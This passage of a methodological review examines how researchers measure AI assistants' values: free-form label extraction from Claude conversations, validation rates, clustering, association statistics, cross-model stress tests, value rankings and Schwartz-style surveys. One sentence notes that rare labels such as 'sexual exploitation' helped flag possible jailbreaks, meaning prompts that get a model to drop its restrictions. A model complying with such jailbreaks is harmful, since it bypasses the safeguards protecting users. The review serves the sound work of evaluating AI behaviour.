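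| Clear communication | – | 1.4% |
| Simplicity | – | 1.3% |
| Precision | – | 1.0% |

According to Huang and colleagues, the assistant's top five labels make up nearly 24% of all mentions of its values. The same five add up to 94.6% in the table because it gives percentages of conversations, and one conversation can have several labels. If each label appears at most once in a conversation, 100 conversations contain about 94.6 mentions of the top five and about 400 mentions altogether, at 4.0 per conversation, and 94.6 / 400 = 23.7%. By the same calculation, the top ten account for about 31% of mentions, which leaves more than two thirds for the other 3,297 labels.

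Three quarters of those labels, or about 2,480, each occur less than 0.04% of the time. If that figure is a share of conversations, each of them appears in fewer than about 124 conversations, and together they account for less than a quarter of all mentions. These rare labels include "filial piety", "national security" and "architectural clarity".

Huang and colleagues contrast the assistant's "extreme concentration" on a few service values with the flatter distribution for users. The figures differ, but the comparison is unfair to the assistant because the judge model could infer professionalism from how the assistant wrote, while a user had to state it. If the same rule had applied to both, users who wrote polite, efficient messages might well have received service labels too.

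An open vocabulary is most useful for capturing rare values, such as "amorality", that a researcher could easily leave out of a list drawn up in advance. The judge model rarely assigned the labels "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", mostly in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 each. These labels clustered around particular tasks, which helped Huang and colleagues identify possible jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and report them to Anthropic's safety teams.

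### What the 98.8% agreement measures

Six reviewers checked the judge model's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research. Its list of the assistant's values matched human judgement in 79 of the 80 (98.8%), though with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. Agreement was 93.8% for users' values and 90.0% for how the assistant responded to those values.

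The reviewers could read the judge model's list of values and its reasoning. They were to think of the values they would have named, check that the list covered them, and check that the reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. They did not have to produce the same labels as the model. This tests whether a list is acceptable, and people tend to accept a sensible answer they would never have given themselves.

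Blind extraction is a harder test. The reviewer reads the conversation and writes down labels without seeing the judge model's, and then the two lists are compared. For the conversation about foreign-exchange trading, a reviewer might write "neutrality", "caution" and "respect for tradition". Only "neutrality" exactly matches one of the model's four labels, so the lists share one of six distinct labels. A lenient comparison would also pair "respect for tradition" with "religious respect". The same reviewer would probably have approved all four of the model's labels if shown them.

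Huang and colleagues rightly point out that a person can hardly be expected to write exactly the same labels, so exact matching would be too strict. But if two quite different lists are both acceptable, they lead to different frequency tables. The 98.8% figure is good evidence that the judge model seldom assigns values with no basis in the conversation, but much weaker evidence that "transparency" belongs in 17.4% of conversations rather than 10% or 30%.

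Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did no inter-rater test, in which several reviewers judge the same conversations separately. Without one, we can't tell whether the high agreement comes from good labels or lenient reviewers. Researchers could check by mixing in lists that belong to other conversations. If reviewers approve "helpfulness, clarity, professionalism" for almost any reply, their approval is weak evidence that the labels fit a particular conversation.

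The choice of judge model raises another doubt, because Claude labelled Claude's own replies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour because its training emphasised helpfulness, but add that it may also understand the principles behind its replies better than an outsider would. Comparing Claude's labels with people's blind labels would help to separate these effects. The labels are also short English keywords, even when the conversation is in another language, so they may miss distinctions that English doesn't make. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of the values that models prefer in everyday dilemmas, cautions that methods that discover values from the data can reproduce the cultural and social biases of the models' training, and so need checks on their validity and stability.

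### Whose value is it?

A label can fit the text but name a value that isn't the assistant's. Huang and colleagues discuss a user who asks Claude to write a religious prayer. The judge model may list "religious devotion", which describes the text well, but it's unclear whether the assistant itself values devotion.

Under Huang and colleagues' definition, devotion counts as a value the assistant expresses when it writes a prayer, because devotion guides what it writes. They also argue that Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with, so its willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance of the value. But this willingness shows only that the assistant doesn't strongly object. It may write a Christian prayer for one user and a secular eulogy for another, and it can hardly be devoted to both outlooks. Huang and colleagues accept that accommodating a request differs from endorsing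 a viewpoint, and say the difference was harder to see in marketing copy and other "real-world" content than in fiction.

The main prompt makes the problem worse by telling the judge model to look for places where the assistant helps the user achieve the user's own values, so the user and the assistant often get the same label. When a user stated a value and the assistant supported it, the same value was labeled for both in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when the assistant strongly resisted. The overlap is much higher for some values, such as "professionalism", which was among the assistant's labels in 69.1% of the conversations where the user stated it. Because the method doesn't record who expressed a value first, it can't distinguish values the assistant repeated from values it introduced.

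Differences in users' requests can also make models look more different than they are. In a separate sample of conversations with Claude 3 Opus, the most common tasks were writing academic papers (17.2%) and creative writing (15.3%). "Academic rigor" and "emotional authenticity" were both more common in that sample than among the Sonnet models' values, as the tasks alone would suggest. Requests may not explain everything, because "emotional authenticity" was also more common for Opus when Huang and colleagues compared only creative writing. But "creative writing" is a broad category, and users may have asked Opus for more emotional stories.

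Whether to count content that the user requested depends on the purpose of the measurement. A safety team should count it, because the team wants to know if Claude produced sexually exploitative text even when a user asked for it. A researcher who wants to describe Claude's character has good reason to exclude it. The stated-only prompt excludes it by telling the judge model to ignore text that is only as value-laden as the user's directions require. Adding the same rule to the main prompt would let a researcher exclude requested content and still count implicit values.

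A similar difficulty arises when the assistant simply does a routine task well. The conversation about shortening product titles passed the subjectivity filter, and the judge model listed the user's values as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. Two of the assistant's four labels, clarity and efficiency, therefore repeat what the user asked for. The other two, helpfulness and practical competence, mean only that the assistant did the task well.

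Huang and colleagues considered removing baseline values such as helpfulness, but kept them because service values make up a large part of what Claude expresses and reflect how Anthropic designed it. This is reasonable for describing a product, but it makes the frequencies hard to interpret. Most successful replies are helpful, so a judge model that applied the "helpfulness" label consistently would use it for most conversations. The judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used it for 23.4%. That figure seems to depend on the model's threshold for applying the label as well as on how helpful the replies were.

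In the published pairs of user and assistant values, "helpfulness" appears in about 28% of the conversations where the user stated no values and about 18% of the others. For "thoroughness", the figures are about 18% and 10%. The judge model may default to generic labels when a conversation contains nothing more specific. Conversations without stated values may also involve more technical work, where thoroughness matters more. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the judge model, for every conversation, whether the assistant was thorough.

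### Whole propositions instead of labels

A label of one to four words also leaves out what the text claims. "Fairness" could come from an argument for standardised tests, because they give every applicant the same questions, or from an argument against them, because some applicants can afford tutors. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by extracting whole sentences.

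Their method distinguishes observations, which are claims presented as facts ("Colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems"), evaluations, which are judgments ("Hospitals in urban areas are corrupt"), and agendas, which are claims about what should happen ("Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns"). It also attributes each sentence to the text's author or to somebody mentioned in the text. In the conversation about foreign-exchange trading, this scheme might attribute "Foreign-exchange trading is forbidden" to the user, "Currency speculation resembles gambling" to some scholars, and "People should consult a qualified scholar" to the assistant, so only the last would count towards the assistant's values.

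Three annotators wrote out the propositions in 512 paragraphs from news articles, academic journals, social media and interviews. Friedman and colleagues used 480 to train two small language models, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, and kept 32 for testing. Two judges who had not taken part in the annotation then rated the extractions of two human annotators, the two trained models and GPT-4, without knowing which was which. GPT-4 was significantly less concise than the others, and one of the human annotators wrote better agendas and better propositions overall. No other difference was statistically significant, and the judges did no better than chance at telling human extractions from machine ones.

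This design is stronger than Huang and colleagues' because the judges rated people and models on the same texts and couldn't favour either. With 32 paragraphs, though, it could detect only large differences. It also doesn't measure how often two annotators would write the same proposition, because the judges were rating quality.

Friedman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 comments on a fictitious news story about colleges dropping test requirements, some supporting the tests and some opposing them. Values extracted as propositions showed that the two sides disagreed about how relevant and how good the tests are, but both strongly supported fair admissions. A study that used short labels could have labeled both sides "fairness" and missed the disagreement. The comments don't reveal GPT-4's own position, since it argued each side on instruction. Friedman and colleagues warn more generally against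 attributing extracted values to whoever wrote a text, and treat them as plausible implications of the text.

Propositions are much harder to count than labels, because two texts rarely yield exactly the same sentence. Friedman and colleagues trained another model to decide whether a text resonates with a given proposition, contradicts it or is neutral. Its F1 was 0.97 on a test set of value statements but only 0.71 to 0.78 on two sets of tweets. Checking 1,000 propositions against 300,000 conversations would also take 300 million judgements, whereas short labels need only one reading of each conversation. Labels are therefore better for surveying all of an assistant's conversations, and propositions for studying one topic, such as what a model says about vaccines.

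### Later studies and newer models

Since late 2025, researchers have applied parts of this procedure to newer models and other developers' models, but they have often restricted what the judge model can answer. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of how consistent models' beliefs are, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 name up to five values for each question, again in phrases of one to four words. The prompt separated primary values, which the text states, from secondary values, which the phrasing implies. GPT-4.1 named the values that a reply agreeing with the question would support, so this list didn't depend on any model's answers. A different prompt covered the values in the replies.

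*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) includes a prompt with nearly the same instructions as Huang and colleagues' prompt, but limits the judge model to 16 values. Besides honesty, empathy and curiosity, they include deception and violence, which few lists of human values would contain. The limit makes sense for that study, which tests whether a particular value became more common in a model's replies. But the judge model can't label values outside the list, so the study would miss any unexpected changes in them.

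*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve leading models the same set of more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which required the model to put one value ahead of another. On the scenarios where the models disagreed most, Claude models prioritised "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity and objectivity" more consistently than other developers' models did, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Differences in what people use each model for can't explain this result, because every model received the same scenarios. However, scenarios selected for disagreement can't show how often a value comes up in ordinary use, which is mainly what free extraction from real conversations measures.

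Other researchers have used Huang and colleagues' labels as fixed lists. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) applies 266 groups of these labels to the open-weight model Olmo-3.1-32B, although the labels came from conversations with Claude.

Anthropic did something similar in its follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. Researchers manually grouped the 3,307 labels into 339 values, and Claude then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 subjective conversations. The researchers split the sample equally between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations per combination. The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so it also addressed part of the attribution problem. If a value appears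 only because users keep asking for it, these controls should remove much of its effect on the comparison between models.

This is no longer free extraction, because the judge model has to assess every value in every conversation. Detecting "thoroughness" therefore no longer depends on whether the judge model happens to mention it. The new risk is false positives. If the judge model wrongly marked 1% of the absent values as present, each conversation would get more than three false labels on average, nearly as many as the 4.0 labels per conversation in the earlier study.

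According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, and Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic reviewed some labels manually and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation changes the language but not the assistant's behaviour, so any large difference in the labels must come from the judge model or the translation. Anthropic still could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

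The list of 339 values also comes from conversations in February 2025, almost all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Opus 4.7 expresses a value that the older models never did, it will be recorded as the nearest entry on the list or not recorded at all.

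## Grouping labels so that models can be compared

A table of label frequencies describes one set of conversations as labeled by one judge model. To compare it with a table for another assistant or another year, a researcher must first decide which labels refer to the same value. Huang and colleagues used a clustering procedure for this, and later studies have reused the resulting list.

### How synonyms split the counts

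When a judge model uses several names for one value, it splits the count between them. In Huang and colleagues' sample, 4.3% of conversations had the label "technical excellence" and no stated user value. The figures for "technical competence" and "technical precision" were 3.4% and 1.5%. If no conversation had more than one of these labels, a single label covering all three would have reached 9.2%, close to the 9.5% for "clarity". Counted separately, each looks less than half as common as "clarity".

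Splitting one value's count between two labels can also look like a difference between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared eight of their ten most common values. One of the two values only on the 3.7 list was "technical competence" (6.6%), just below "technical excellence" (7.0%), which was on both lists. The newer model may have expressed a new value, or the judge may have used "technical competence" more often as a second label for an old one.

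Labels are even harder to compare when the judge or prompt differs. *VAL-Bench* prompts GPT-4.1 to include morally bad values and give them negative-sounding names, but the prompt for Claude's conversations lacks these instructions. The same compliant reply might therefore be labeled "servility" in *VAL-Bench* and "accommodation" in the Claude study. If a judge writes its labels in another language, they also have to be translated. The German "Gründlichkeit" could become "thoroughness" or "diligence", and the English counts would depend on the translator's choice.

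### From 3,307 labels to five groups

Huang and colleagues arranged their labels in a hierarchy of four levels, with the labels themselves as the lowest. They first converted each label into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then sorted the embeddings into neighbourhoods with k-means, a standard algorithm. It places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

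For each neighbourhood, the procedure generates candidate names and descriptions for broader groups, using labels inside the neighbourhood and just outside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku then removes duplicate candidates. The procedure assigns each label to the best-fitting group, in random order so that early assignments don't systematically influence later ones, and then rewrites each group's name and description to match the labels assigned to it. The process repeats with the groups in place of the labels until it reaches the top level.

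A formula sets the target number of groups at each level:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of groups at level l, n_base is the number of labels, n_top is the number of groups wanted at the top, and L is the number of levels. With 3,307 labels, five top groups and four levels, the ratio is (5/3,307)^(1/3), or about 0.115. Each level should have about 11.5% as many entries as the one below, which gives roughly 380, 44 and 5 groups. The study ended with 266, 26 and 5. Removing duplicate candidates probably explains most of the shortfall, since it can only reduce the number of groups.

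The researchers chose the number five before the clustering started. The procedure would have returned four top groups or eight if they had asked for them, so the result is no evidence that an assistant's values fall into five natural kinds. These are the groups and their shares of all value mentions:

| Top-level group | Share of mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Effective work, quality standards, use of resources |
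| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logical consistency, careful reasoning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect between people |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment of people and information |
| Personal | 11.1% | Individual growth, self-expression, wellbeing |

The shares are sensitive to where a few common labels are placed, because each label can have only one parent. "Clarity" makes up about 4% of all mentions and could reasonably count as practical or epistemic, so moving it would shift about four percentage points between those groups. "Transparency" is slightly more common and could be epistemic or protective. The gap between the protective and personal groups is less than three points, which is smaller than the share of either label.

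Embeddings often place opposites such as "risk-taking" and "risk avoidance" close together because people use them in similar sentences, which is a particular problem for grouping values. The reassignment step can separate such pairs if the candidate groups allow it. Huang and colleagues also reviewed every group by hand, but they describe this as rewriting unclear, wordy or inaccurate names and descriptions, not as checking that each label belongs in its group.

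Running the procedure again on new data produces new groups. Huang and colleagues grouped users' tasks in the same way, separately for each sample of conversations. The fiction writing group was named "Generate structured creative fiction across diverse literary genres" in the main sample and "Creative fiction writing and narrative development across genres" in the sample for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they had to match the two by judgement. Two research groups that each clustered their own value labels would have to do the same for every entry on their lists.

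### Testing which values go with which tasks

With the labels in place, Huang and colleagues tested whether a value came up more often in some tasks than in others. For each pair of a value i and a task j, they compared the observed count, O, with the count they would expect if the two were unrelated, E. The expected count is the value's total times the task's total, divided by the number of observations. The adjusted Pearson residual is

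r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p_i)(1 − p_j))

where p_i and p_j are the shares of all observations that have the value and the task.

In an invented example, "historical accuracy" appears in 50 of 1,000 observations and discussions of history appear in 100. If the two were unrelated, they would be expected to appear together 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5 times, but they appear together 15 times. Their shares are 0.05 and 0.10, so the residual is (15 − 5) / √(5 × 0.95 × 0.90), or about 4.8.

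Residuals from unrelated features roughly follow a normal distribution, so a single one would exceed 2 in size about 5% of the time by chance, and a study that tests 3,307 values will find many such cases. Huang and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5% error rate by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to 4.33, which the invented result exceeds.

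The association with history discussions would not be detected if the judge model had used two names for the same value. Suppose half of the 50 mentions used "historical accuracy" and half used "factual fidelity", and the two names appeared in history discussions eight and seven times, respectively. Each name would have an expected count of 2.5, and the residuals of 3.7 and 3.0 would both be below the threshold, although the conversations are the same.

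The threshold corrects for the number of values but not for the number of tasks. Testing 3,307 values against 458 groups of tasks (the middle level of the study's task hierarchy) takes about 1.5 million tests, for which the same correction would require a residual of about 5.5. This stricter threshold makes little difference to the associations that Huang and colleagues highlight, such as a residual of 24.55 between "historical accuracy" and the analysis of controversial historical events, but it matters more for borderline cases. The test also assumes that observations are independent, although one conversation usually contributes several labels.

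Huang and colleagues use residuals to say that one association is stronger than another, which is more doubtful. In the invented example, the value appears three times as often as expected. With ten times as many conversations in the same proportions, that ratio would stay the same, but the residual would rise from 4.8 to 15.3. A residual mostly measures how confident one can be that an association exists. Its size depends on the number of conversations and on how common the value is, so residuals from a large sample of one model and a small sample of another are not directly comparable. The ratio of observed to expected counts is easier to compare, but it is erratic when the counts are tiny.

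### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus

Huang and colleagues also compared models, using separate samples of conversations from 27 February to 6 March 2025. They describe Claude 3 Opus as more "values-laden" than the Sonnet models because it more often strongly supported users' values and also more often strongly resisted them. Strong resistance includes refusing a request.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
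|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 700,000 | 14,841 |
| Subjective conversations | 301,753 (43.1%) | 9,218 (62.1%) |
| No user values to respond to | 37.2% | 19.1% |
| Strong support, all subjective conversations | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Strong resistance, all subjective conversations | 2.1% | 9.5% |
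| Strong resistance, creative writing | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The samples differ in size, and a larger share of the Opus conversations passed the subjectivity filter. Users also expressed values in more of the Opus conversations. An assistant can support or resist a user's value only if the user expresses one, so Opus had more opportunities to do both.

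Huang and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing the models within two common tasks, and concluded that Opus's tendencies persist. Their figures support this in only one of the four comparisons. Opus still gave strong support much more often in creative writing, but less often in software development, and it resisted less often than 3.7 Sonnet in both tasks. Creative writing made up 15.3% of the Opus sample, so it accounts for only about 1.2 of the 9.5 percentage points of strong resistance. Nearly all the rest came from tasks without a matched comparison. Opus may have been stricter in those tasks, or its users may have asked for more things that any Claude model would refuse.

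The gap in sample size also affects which labels appear in the results, because the privacy rule removes very rare ones. A value that appears in 0.04% of conversations would occur about 120 times in the 3.7 Sonnet sample but only about four times in the Opus sample, where the rule might delete it. If a rare value is missing from the Opus results, that is therefore weak evidence that Opus didn't express it. Drawing equal numbers of conversations from each model would fix this. Anthropic did so in its July 2026 follow-up, which found consistent differences between three newer Claude models, though these were small relative to the variation between conversations.

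### Borrowing the labels for other models

The published labels let researchers study other companies' models with the same vocabulary. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* started from 150,000 random pairs of labels, under 3% of the 5.5 million possible pairs. Three models each wrote about a third of the questions, which were meant to make an assistant choose between the two values in a pair. The researchers then produced two more versions of each question, one for each value, in which the user already leaned towards that value. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 questions and used a varied subset of 300,000 in the main analysis.

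Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered every question. Claude 4 Opus scored the answers. For each question, it first wrote a rubric describing seven possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched each real answer to the closest description. The researchers chose this method because models give unreliable numbers when asked for a score directly. They measured disagreement between models as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, calculated it separately for each of the question's two values, and used the larger result. A disagreement of 1.5 or more means that at least two models were three or more points apart. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 43,960 questions that met this threshold.

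In the comparison of the models' characters, Claude 4 Opus read the twelve answers to a question together and named, in its own words, the values that set each answer apart. An embedding model then placed each name in the nearest of the 26 second-level groups from *Values in the Wild*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often expressed "emotional depth", while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. Some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others, but these differences didn't correspond neatly to company.

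The study's design may exaggerate or misplace these differences. The judge looked for what was distinctive about each answer, so it would tend to leave out values that all the models shared. Each label goes to the nearest group, even when none of the 26 fits well. The groups also come from conversations with Claude, so a value that only Grok expresses would still have to go into one of them.

A post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that publish research on AI safety, used the same 43,960 questions to rank values. Its author, Tim, calls it an interim note on a lightly explored topic. The ranking treats each question as a contest between two labels, which a label wins if the model's answer favours it more. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of such contests into a ranking, gives each label a strength θ, so that

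ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_A − θ_B + b

where P is the probability that label A beats label B, and b allows for questions phrased in favour of one side. For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" −0.02. If the phrasing is neutral, that difference gives "dramatic craft" an 85% chance of winning. For Grok 4 the strengths were 3.69 and −3.41, and the chance is 99.9%.

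Schwartz defines a value partly by what its holder would give up for it. Unlike label frequencies, rankings of this kind test for that, because they come from contests between two labels.

However, there is little data for each label. The questions contain 3,302 labels, so each appears in about 27 contests on average. Tim had a language model merge labels that sounded alike, but this only reduced the list to 2,940 and raised the average to about 30. Using the 266 groups would give about 330 contests per group. Tim suggests that stronger grouping might improve the predictions and make the results easier to interpret.

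To test the rankings, Tim computed them from 90% of the questions and predicted the winners in the other 10%, repeating this with 50 random splits. The predictions were correct 88.1% of the time for Grok 4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Tim also tested the rankings with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model holds long conversations with another and a grader scores the result. Across 20 pairs of values, four models favoured the predicted value more often than chance, though GPT-4.1-mini did so less reliably. Tim had chosen pairs for which the rankings predicted clear preferences, so the test provides little evidence about values that are ranked close together. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's top-ranked values generally didn't make the model less likely to refuse.

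Tim also reports that the rankings for Claude and Grok are negatively correlated. This may result from the choice of questions rather than from opposing values. The researchers kept only questions on which the twelve models disagreed strongly, and two models that agree on most questions can look like opposites on the rest. A random sample of the 300,000 questions would give a fairer comparison.

### One scale for models and people

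Researchers can use borrowed labels as a common list for comparing models with each other, but they still need a list such as Schwartz's to compare models with human surveys. Schwartz's list also lets researchers in different countries and years measure the same values without coordinating.

Several projects use his list or the human surveys that go with it. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) gave six models a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire 300 times each. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists a study by Zhang and Han that gave the Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models from ten developers, with six of the models tested in both Chinese and English. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey, both directly and as realistic requests for advice.

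A common list also makes it possible to combine results. In their review, Ye and colleagues summarise several studies by saying that language models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and to oppose power and achievement. They could not have summarised the studies this way if each one had produced thousands of its own labels.

But the summary conflicts with *Do LLMs Have Values?*, where most of the leading models resembled people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The models in the two sets of studies differ, and their values may really have changed. The earlier results also come largely from Schwartz's own questionnaires, which the 2026 study did not use, so it isn't clear that both measure the same thing under the label "power".

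Even two of Schwartz's own questionnaires, the Schwartz Value Survey and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, have different response scales. A score of 5 means something different in each, so a researcher can compare the order of the values across the two but not the scores themselves.

### When a shared name hides a different meaning

Psychologists call the condition that these comparisons need measurement invariance. A questionnaire is invariant across two groups if people from either group who hold a value equally strongly tend to give the same answers. A simple version writes the answer to one item as

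x = τ + λη + ε

where η is the strength of the value, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, τ is the answer a respondent would give when η is zero, and ε is random error. Comparing group averages requires both τ and λ to be the same in the two groups.

Suppose a person and a model hold a value equally strongly, with η = 2, and answer an item with λ = 1. If τ is 2 for the person and 3.5 for the model, perhaps because training has taught the model to endorse anything that sounds admirable, their average answers are 4 and 5.5. The difference comes entirely from how the model answers questions, but it makes the model seem to hold the value more strongly. If λ also differs, changes over time can't be compared between the two groups either.

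When a questionnaire has several items for each value, researchers can test for this by checking whether the items relate to one another in the same way in both groups. Huang and colleagues doubt that scores on human tests mean much for language models, and cite several studies that question using the tests this way.

The same objection applies to their own labels, because one label can cover different values. When users expressed "authenticity", the three most common tasks were writing marketing content, writing fiction and preparing materials to advance a career. Making an advertisement sound authentic is very different from refusing to hide one's beliefs. If one assistant mostly writes advertisements and another mostly discusses personal problems, equal counts for "authenticity" don't mean that they express the same value. "Creative freedom" is also ambiguous. Claude was unusually likely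 both to resist it and to support it strongly, probably because some users invoked it to get violent content and others while planning a more fulfilling career.

The labels in the stress-test questions also do not mean quite what they suggest. Tim gives the example of a volunteer who asks about recovering deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. The question is meant to set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and said that only authorised investigators should handle the evidence, so that it would be admissible in court. The answer scored only 2 out of 6 for "legal justice", although a concern for proper procedure is arguably part of legal justice. Readers can find out what a label's score measures by reading all the questions that use the label, but few readers of a ranking will do this.

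Free labels are also harder to test for invariance than a questionnaire, because each label is a single yes-or-no mark. A researcher who has only one item for "authenticity" can't check whether items correlate in the same way for two models. It would help to write three or four specific questions for each label, such as whether the assistant admitted a weakness or avoided an exaggerated claim, and have the judge model answer them separately.

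### How to make label counts comparable

The simplest repair is to freeze the list. A study extracts labels freely once, merges the synonyms, publishes the result and then has the judge model mark only those labels in all later data. The merging still involves choices. Researchers have reduced essentially the same labels to lists of very different lengths:

| Who grouped the labels | How | Entries |
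|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Clustering, with names edited by hand | 266, 26 or 5, depending on the level |
| Anthropic (2026) | By hand | 339 |
| Tim | One language model with the whole list in its prompt | 2,940 |

Any of these lists can be used to compare models, provided that the same list is used for every model. Results that use different lists have to be recomputed from the original labels before they can be compared.

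Judges can apply the same frozen list differently. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) selected 48 values relevant to everyday moral dilemmas from one level of the published hierarchy. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose up to five of these for each explanation that a model gave when deciding who was to blame. To check these choices, the researchers divided the number of values that two judges both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Gemini's overlap was 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.53 with both Kimi K2.5 and a human judge. When Gemini repeated the task with different random seeds and settings, the overlap between its own runs was only 0.64. For comparison, two lists of five values have an overlap of 0.67 if they share four values and 0.43 if they share three.

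Running the same judge twice produces nearly as much disagreement as switching judges, so most of the disagreement doesn't come from the switch. Random disagreement of this kind averages out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent difference remains, for example if one judge always marks "empathy" more readily. Average overlap can't distinguish the two, so a study has to report how often each judge marks each value on the same texts.

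Comparisons over time must also account for changes in the judge models, because developers replace those too, as Anthropic did between its two studies. The earlier judge listed "thoroughness" in 14.3% of conversations. If the new judge marked it in 30% of the later ones, researchers could interpret the rise by running the new judge on the old conversations. If it found thoroughness in 26% of those, 11.7 of the 15.7 percentage points would come from the change of judge and only 4 from changes in the models, the users or their requests. This works only if the company still has the old conversations, and privacy rules may prevent it from keeping them. A small public set of conversations that every new judge labels would serve the same purpose.

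Giving all models the same prompts, as in the stress test, removes the differences between their users. But somebody has to write or choose the prompts, and the results then describe behaviour on those prompts. Researchers who want to know what people encounter when they use each assistant can sample real requests and send every model the same ones, or use statistical controls as Anthropic did in 2026. Controls are weaker because they adjust only for the differences someone thought to record.

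Researchers can map labels to Schwartz's values to compare them with human surveys. Huang and colleagues report that each of these values seems to have an equivalent in their hierarchy. For example, they match stimulation to "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor". The matches are loose, since intellectual curiosity fits at least as well under self-direction, which includes independent thought. Another coder could move that whole group of labels to self-direction, which would change the scores for both values.

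It is also easier to find labels that fit a Schwartz value than to find a Schwartz value that fits each label. Few human frameworks include values such as "logical coherence", and a researcher who forces such labels into the ten values will inflate the score of whichever value seems nearest, probably achievement or self-direction. It is safer to have several people map the labels independently, allow "none" as an answer, and publish how often they agree. Readers can then recompute the Schwartz scores with the disputed labels moved or left out, and check whether two models still differ.

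## Scoring text on any value one names

Named-value scoring uses judge models to score the original text directly on any value researchers name, including Schwartz's, so they don't need to map free labels onto his values. Much of the training data for these judge models comes from a project on moral disagreement.

### ValuePrism and Kaleido

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to model how several values can bear on one decision at once. They took 1.3 million short situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgements, and filtered them down to 31,000. For each one, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, explained each, and marked whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has about 218,000 entries. About 97,700 of them are values, with about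 4,200 different names.

Sorensen and colleagues then trained a model called Kaleido on this data to perform four tasks. The two that matter most for measurement are relevance, where Kaleido judges whether a value matters in a situation, and valence, where it judges whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could do either depending on context. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty is relevant and opposes the action, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. Kaleido also generates relevant values and explains them, so it can name values without being given any.

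Kaleido gives a probability for each possible answer, which makes it easy to turn its judgements into numbers. To score an action a, Sorensen and colleagues multiply each value's relevance R by its valence V and add up the results:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

A user who wants to ignore a value can set its weight to zero.

Crowd workers checked a tenth of ValuePrism. All three reviewers of an entry approved it in 91% of cases and approved its valence in 87%. Reviewers suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35% of the time, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4's list was complete, because they saw the list first and, as Sorensen and colleagues note, people didn't seem to find it easy to think of additions.

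The relevance task has a more serious weakness. Its positive examples are values GPT-4 listed for a situation, and its negative examples are values GPT-4 listed for other situations. Kaleido therefore learns to predict what GPT-4 would list, which is not quite what people find relevant. Sorensen and colleagues tested the difference by asking 18 people about each of 700 entries. Kaleido's relevance score correlated only weakly with the share of people who called the entry relevant (0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size), so the scores account for at most a tenth of the variation in people's answers. Kaleido did much better on valence, where crowd workers agreed with 92.0% of the main version's labels and 93.1% of GPT-4's.

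### From a text to a score

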